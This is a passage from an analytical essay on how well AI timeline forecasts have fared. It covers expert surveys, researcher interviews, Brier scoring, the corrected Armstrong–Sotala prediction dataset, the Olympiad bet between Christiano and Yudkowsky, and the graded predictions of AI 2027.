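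The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an expert panel's forecasts, from late 2025, of likely signs of the feedback loop. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. It would likely rise much more if AI had replaced most of their researchers by then, so the typical expert probably didn't expect that. Yet the median expert also gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with no more than five employees would each have been valued at $10 billion, or at least $2 billion per employee. The two forecasts concern different kinds of company, but they are hard to reconcile.

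### Interviews about automating AI research

Interviews can show the reasoning that survey numbers leave out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

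Seventeen, a majority, described a path in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the reason they gave most often was that it would speed up every other risk.

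The interviewees disagreed about the obstacles. Sixteen doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad, which matches the failures of AI agents on real research projects.

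People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. But one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and visible rather than explosive.

Each side had explanations for the split. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. An academic said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being seen as "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics answered that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Some company staff added that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would divide the two groups even if nobody changed their mind. All of these explanations could be true at once, so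 the split doesn't show which group is right.

The interviews are good evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive, but they don't reliably show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who already worried about the subject were probably more likely to accept. One author devised the categories alone, and an AI model sorted some of the answers. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves, but in the results the figure is ten of the 20 who took a clear position, with six more saying it would depend.

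### Who answers, and what they know

The large surveys have a milder version of the same problem. About 21% of the researchers invited in 2016 replied, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2023 most groups replied at similar rates, which makes some kinds of bias less likely. But researchers of the same age, country and seniority may differ in how much they care about AGI, and those who care more are more likely to answer. This effect can be strong in surveys that rely on volunteers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical respondent to one such survey as a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040 and fears the consequences.

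Being able to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Most of the researchers surveyed work on a narrow technical problem and have no training in assigning probabilities to events decades away. Superforecasters have a good forecasting record, but mainly on political questions that resolved within a few years.

Sarma and colleagues note that some AI company leaders, in early 2026, expected AGI within one to four years. Company leaders have the best view of unreleased systems, but they also have the most to gain from being believed. Their financial interest doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to ask what evidence they would show an outsider.

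### Can the early tail support a plan?

Turchin planned around the year when the 2016 survey's curve reached 5%, and argued that dismissing the early part of the curve as noise would be arbitrary. That is fair, but treating the early part as a measurement also has problems.

Much of that part of the curve comes from the analysts' choices. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100 has not given a probability for 2022, so the curve's value for that year depends on the formula used to fit it.

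Averaging forecasts can also hide disagreement. If 90 out of 100 researchers see no chance of AI before 2022 and the other ten see a 50% chance, the average is 5%. It is also 5% if all 100 agree on 5%. A planner might reasonably respond differently to these two cases, but the combined curve is the same at that point.

People are also unreliable when they estimate small probabilities. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds of one in some number. The answer format probably affects Turchin's 5% much less, because 5% is a larger and more familiar kind of number than one in 15 million, but nobody has measured that effect.

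Groups of forecasters disagree most, in relative terms, about the earliest dates. The 2022 tournament asked for the probability that Bostrom would accept that AGI exists by each of three years:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

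If probability rises evenly between these dates, the superforecasters' estimate reaches Turchin's 5% in about 2034 and the experts' estimate reaches it before 2028. His own reading of the 2016 survey gave 2022. A safety programme that had to be ready by the 5% date could therefore have had a deadline anywhere from 2022 to about 2034, depending on the forecast its planners used.

The tail supports the weaker claim that enough informed people take an early arrival seriously for a planner to prepare for one, but it doesn't show which year to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying decisions to observable events instead, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Time horizons are already at about a working week, so the first of these events may come well before the experts' median date for AGI.

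## How the predictions have been scored

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. In 2017 V. Shakirov, whose work Turchin cites, gave a 70% chance that AGI would arrive before 2027. There is still no agreed way to tell whether that forecast has come true, since a leading model might count as an AGI on DeepMind's grid but not by Epoch AI's standard for its staff. Anyone scoring a forecast first has to decide what would count as success, preferably before the deadline.

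### Ways to judge a forecast

Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. Good ones specify a date, a test and a judge. In the 2022 tournament, Bostrom is the judge of whether AGI exists, which leaves the question to one philosopher's opinion but means it will get a clear answer.

Calibration is how well a forecaster's probabilities match what happens. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts, and good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

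The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Shakirov's forecast scores 0.09 if AGI arrives in time and 0.49 if it doesn't. The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance is q, their average score will be

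q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q.

Forecasters can provisionally grade a long scenario before it ends by comparing its predicted pace of progress with the real one. If the scenario predicts that AI will reach some level in six months and AI actually takes ten, progress ran at 60% of the predicted pace. This method assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and that only the speed is wrong.

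### Why an earliest date is hard to score

Turchin put the chance of Dangerous AI before 2030 at about 10%, while T. Baumann's opposing estimate was less than 1% within a decade. Treating both as forecasts of the same event, with Baumann's as exactly 1%, gives these scores:

| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

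If no event occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it a 10% chance both score almost perfectly, and their scores differ by less than 0.01. The first gave no event a 99% probability and the second 90%, so the outcome favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 24 independent forecasts of this kind, all without an event, to favour the 1% forecaster by ten to one, and Turchin made one.

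If the event happens, it immediately favours Turchin by ten to one, even though his Brier score would be 0.81, far worse than a 50% forecast would get. A single Brier score is therefore a poor way to judge a warning about an unlikely disaster. It makes more sense to compare the warning with rival forecasts and check whether its reasoning holds up in the meantime.

### Ninety-five old predictions

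A misread spreadsheet led the best-known study of past AI predictions to find that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts'. The study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The paper attributed 62 of them to experts and 33 to non-experts.

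The predicted dates for AI clustered 16 to 25 years after the predictions were made, a range that included 34% of the supposed experts' predictions and 39% of the others. One explanation is that a date about 20 years off makes a predictor's work seem important but won't embarrass them during their career. Another is that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this second explanation because only 12 of the 55 predictions they tested fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

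Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these had a similar spread of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same biases. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a prediction of AI in 20 years made after 1992 could not yet have failed by 2012.

Katja Grace found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala (2012). AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column the paper used to identify experts most likely recorded how each person had reached their predicted date, with "expert authority" as one of eight methods. An AI researcher who used a model could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts' opinions could count as an expert. Five people, including Good, appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala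 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could make it only because the data were public. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the original finding in 2026.

The clustering survived the correction. Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
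| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Predictions differ by the predictor's field. In AI Impacts's (2015) edited dataset, the median date among predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 people, respectively. The gap may also have little to do with knowledge, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it.

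Converting a remark into a date also takes judgement. Armstrong's method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, because it could treat the second as a range. His median for the whole dataset was 2030, while AI Impacts' two readings gave medians of 2033 and 2037.

Public predictions also overrepresent people with something exciting to announce. AI Impacts found that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar people. Most computer scientists in a 1970s survey apparently thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but the dataset seems to count that whole survey as one prediction. The record of early overconfidence may therefore reflect the people who made public predictions more than the field as a whole.

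AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. That seems right. If forecasters keep saying that human-level AI is 20 years away, that is a reason to distrust their method, but it doesn't show that their latest date is wrong. Those who said "20 years" in 2010 will have been correct if human-level AI arrives in 2030.

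### How forecasting panels have done

Panels that answer precise questions leave a better record. The 2022 tournament, whose full name is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability the two groups had given to what AI actually achieved:

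| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the specialists gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the Olympiad question is treated as a single yes-or-no forecast, the specialists' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. But language models improved faster than expected, which could have caused all four errors, so the questions are not independent tests.

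The forecasters expected too much progress on climate, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score very well until something changes, for the same reason that the 1% forecaster outscores the 10% forecaster in most years. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical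 individual's, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust, but it found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and the probability they gave to catastrophes by 2100.

Panels have sometimes expected too much of AI. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey whose respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 88% by the end of 2025; it reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. In 2026 some prominent errors were also underestimates, including Cotra's forecast of time horizons. The record doesn't support a fixed correction, such as moving every panel's date forward by five years.

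### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted to test their disagreement about takeoff on a question that would resolve soon, but they had trouble finding one. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so their predictions look the same until that point. Christiano was willing to bet that the world economy would grow very fast before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the catastrophe was already close, leaving him little time to use the money.

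Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

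In July 2025 two companies reached the standard. The Independent reported that the Olympiad's president had confirmed Google DeepMind's score of 35 out of 42 points, equivalent to five complete solutions. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model also performed at gold level, but that the company tested it on the problems without entering the contest. Christiano accepted that the answer was yes.

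Yudkowsky therefore won, though neither forecast was good. His Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Together with his 8% forecast for gold, those figures imply that he gave AI about a 13% chance of gold if takeoff was going to be hard and about 6% if it wasn't. By his own numbers, the medal was moderate evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

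The bet's result is better evidence that AI was progressing quickly than that its progress will be sudden. Christiano said that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and his argument for smooth progress applies mainly to crowded and valuable fields. Each man had spent at most a few hours on his estimate. An AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before gold. Christiano was wrong about the date, but his theory of takeoff does predict that a weaker version will come first.

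### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then develops superintelligence, both in 2027. The group has since graded the scenario twice. In February 2026 it estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

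| Prediction | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-sized leader earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months | Miss |
| AI agents impressive but unreliable, with few regular users | Broadly so | Hit |

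The scenario also predicted that AI would become good at hacking. In February the group thought it was unclear how well models could hack without human help, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests have since largely confirmed the prediction.

The score for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the group's published graph contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as the line the group's model should have produced. The second ratio is the fair test of the model, but the first is the fair test of what readers were told. Sarma and colleagues complain that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce influential forecasting models or look for coding errors in them, and the error in this graph shows why such checks are needed.

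The method of averaging makes a similar difference. The group first averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group reasonably preferred the lower figures because it was more interested in what AI could do with chips than in how many chips companies had.

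### From pace to date

The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication, in January 2027, and ends after 33 months. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months become 21/0.65, or about 32, and 33 months become about 51. Counting from April 2025, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Other paces give other dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
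| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

By this arithmetic, changing only the choice of average, from 84% to 58%, moves the start from May 2027 to April 2028. The group also expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future. Its February estimate, which allows for this, was a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The conversion lengthens a 12-month takeoff to about 18 months, but none of the graded predictions was about takeoff. Their grades reflect how fast AI progressed while people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over that research, the earlier pace may be a poor guide to takeoff, which could be faster or slower than it suggests.

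In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. But it had also removed some predictions from the list, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, among them the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and some older forecasts about computing power. The higher estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress had caught up. The largest remaining error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly grown in the survey the group used. A reader pointed out that public attention has no effect on how fast AI improves and so doesn't belong in an estimate of pace. The scenario had also expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the group noted that this had not happened.

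In both rounds the authors graded their own predictions. They published every prediction and its grade in February, and some readers disagreed. One objected that no company can be 0–2 months ahead when each leads in a different area. Another thought the group's estimates of how much AI speeds up research were too uncertain to grade, because nearly all the data were people's own impressions.

Measurements by others allow two rough checks. The group's model implied that AI would have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about one working week in the autumn, and if the 80% horizon is still five times shorter, it was about one working day. That is a fifteenth of the predicted length. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about 14 months to reach three weeks, which would make the scenario nearly a year late on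 this measure.

The other check is more favourable to *AI 2027*, which predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's evaluation of Anthropic suggests that AI had raised the pace of progress there to about 1.7 times its earlier level by October. The two figures are close, though they don't measure quite the same thing and METR's involves a good deal of guesswork. Overall, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but it has been much more accurate than most forecasts from 2025 and earlier.

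### Turchin's forecast in December 2026

Turchin's forecast has three years left, and its score depends on what counts as Dangerous AI. He gave a concrete test for a "robotic brain" (a robot should be able to prepare breakfast) but no comparable test for danger.

No known system meets his strict definition, under which the AI makes a global catastrophe almost inevitable. If that is still true at the end of 2029, his 10% will score 0.01. If he had spread the 10% evenly over the eight years from 2022 to 2029, five of which have almost passed, the chance for the remaining three would be 3.75 out of 93.75, or 4%. That calculation uses only the passage of time, but AI has also become far better at hacking, mathematics and long tasks than most forecasters expected, which is a reason to put the chance above 4%.

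Turchin's looser definition requires only the power to create a risk of global catastrophe. A judge could argue that some models already meet it, given their hacking skills and the precautions their makers have taken against their use in making biological weapons. But nobody has shown that any existing system could cause a catastrophe that meets Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths. For now, the fairest judgement is that the looser definition is unproven but much closer to being met than the strict one. If a judge ruled that the prediction had come true under the looser definition, Turchin would get a poor Brier score of 0.81, even though his warning had proved justified.

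Turchin's forecast has held up well as a warning. His estimate of a 10% chance before 2030 looks more reasonable in 2026 than Baumann's figure of less than 1%, even though the catastrophe they were discussing has not occurred. His reasoning has held up less well. Most of his separate trend projections failed, and general models have so far come closer to being dangerous than the narrow biological tool he expected. He also wrote in 2021 that the first types might appear in five years. That prediction is too tentative to score, but 2026 now looks like a good estimate.

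### What nobody can score yet

Forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If Turchin's article helped persuade a company to restrict a dangerous model and no catastrophe followed, its forecast would get the same Brier score as a false alarm.

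The larger gap concerns takeoff, the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, which nobody has yet observed. Every result described here is about the approach to human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones, and no forecasts of AGI have resolved that could be used to check. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, but they are also mostly about the approach to human-level AI. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, a forecast that superintelligence will follow within two years can't be proved wrong before 2031, and one that allows thirty years can't be proved wrong before 2059.
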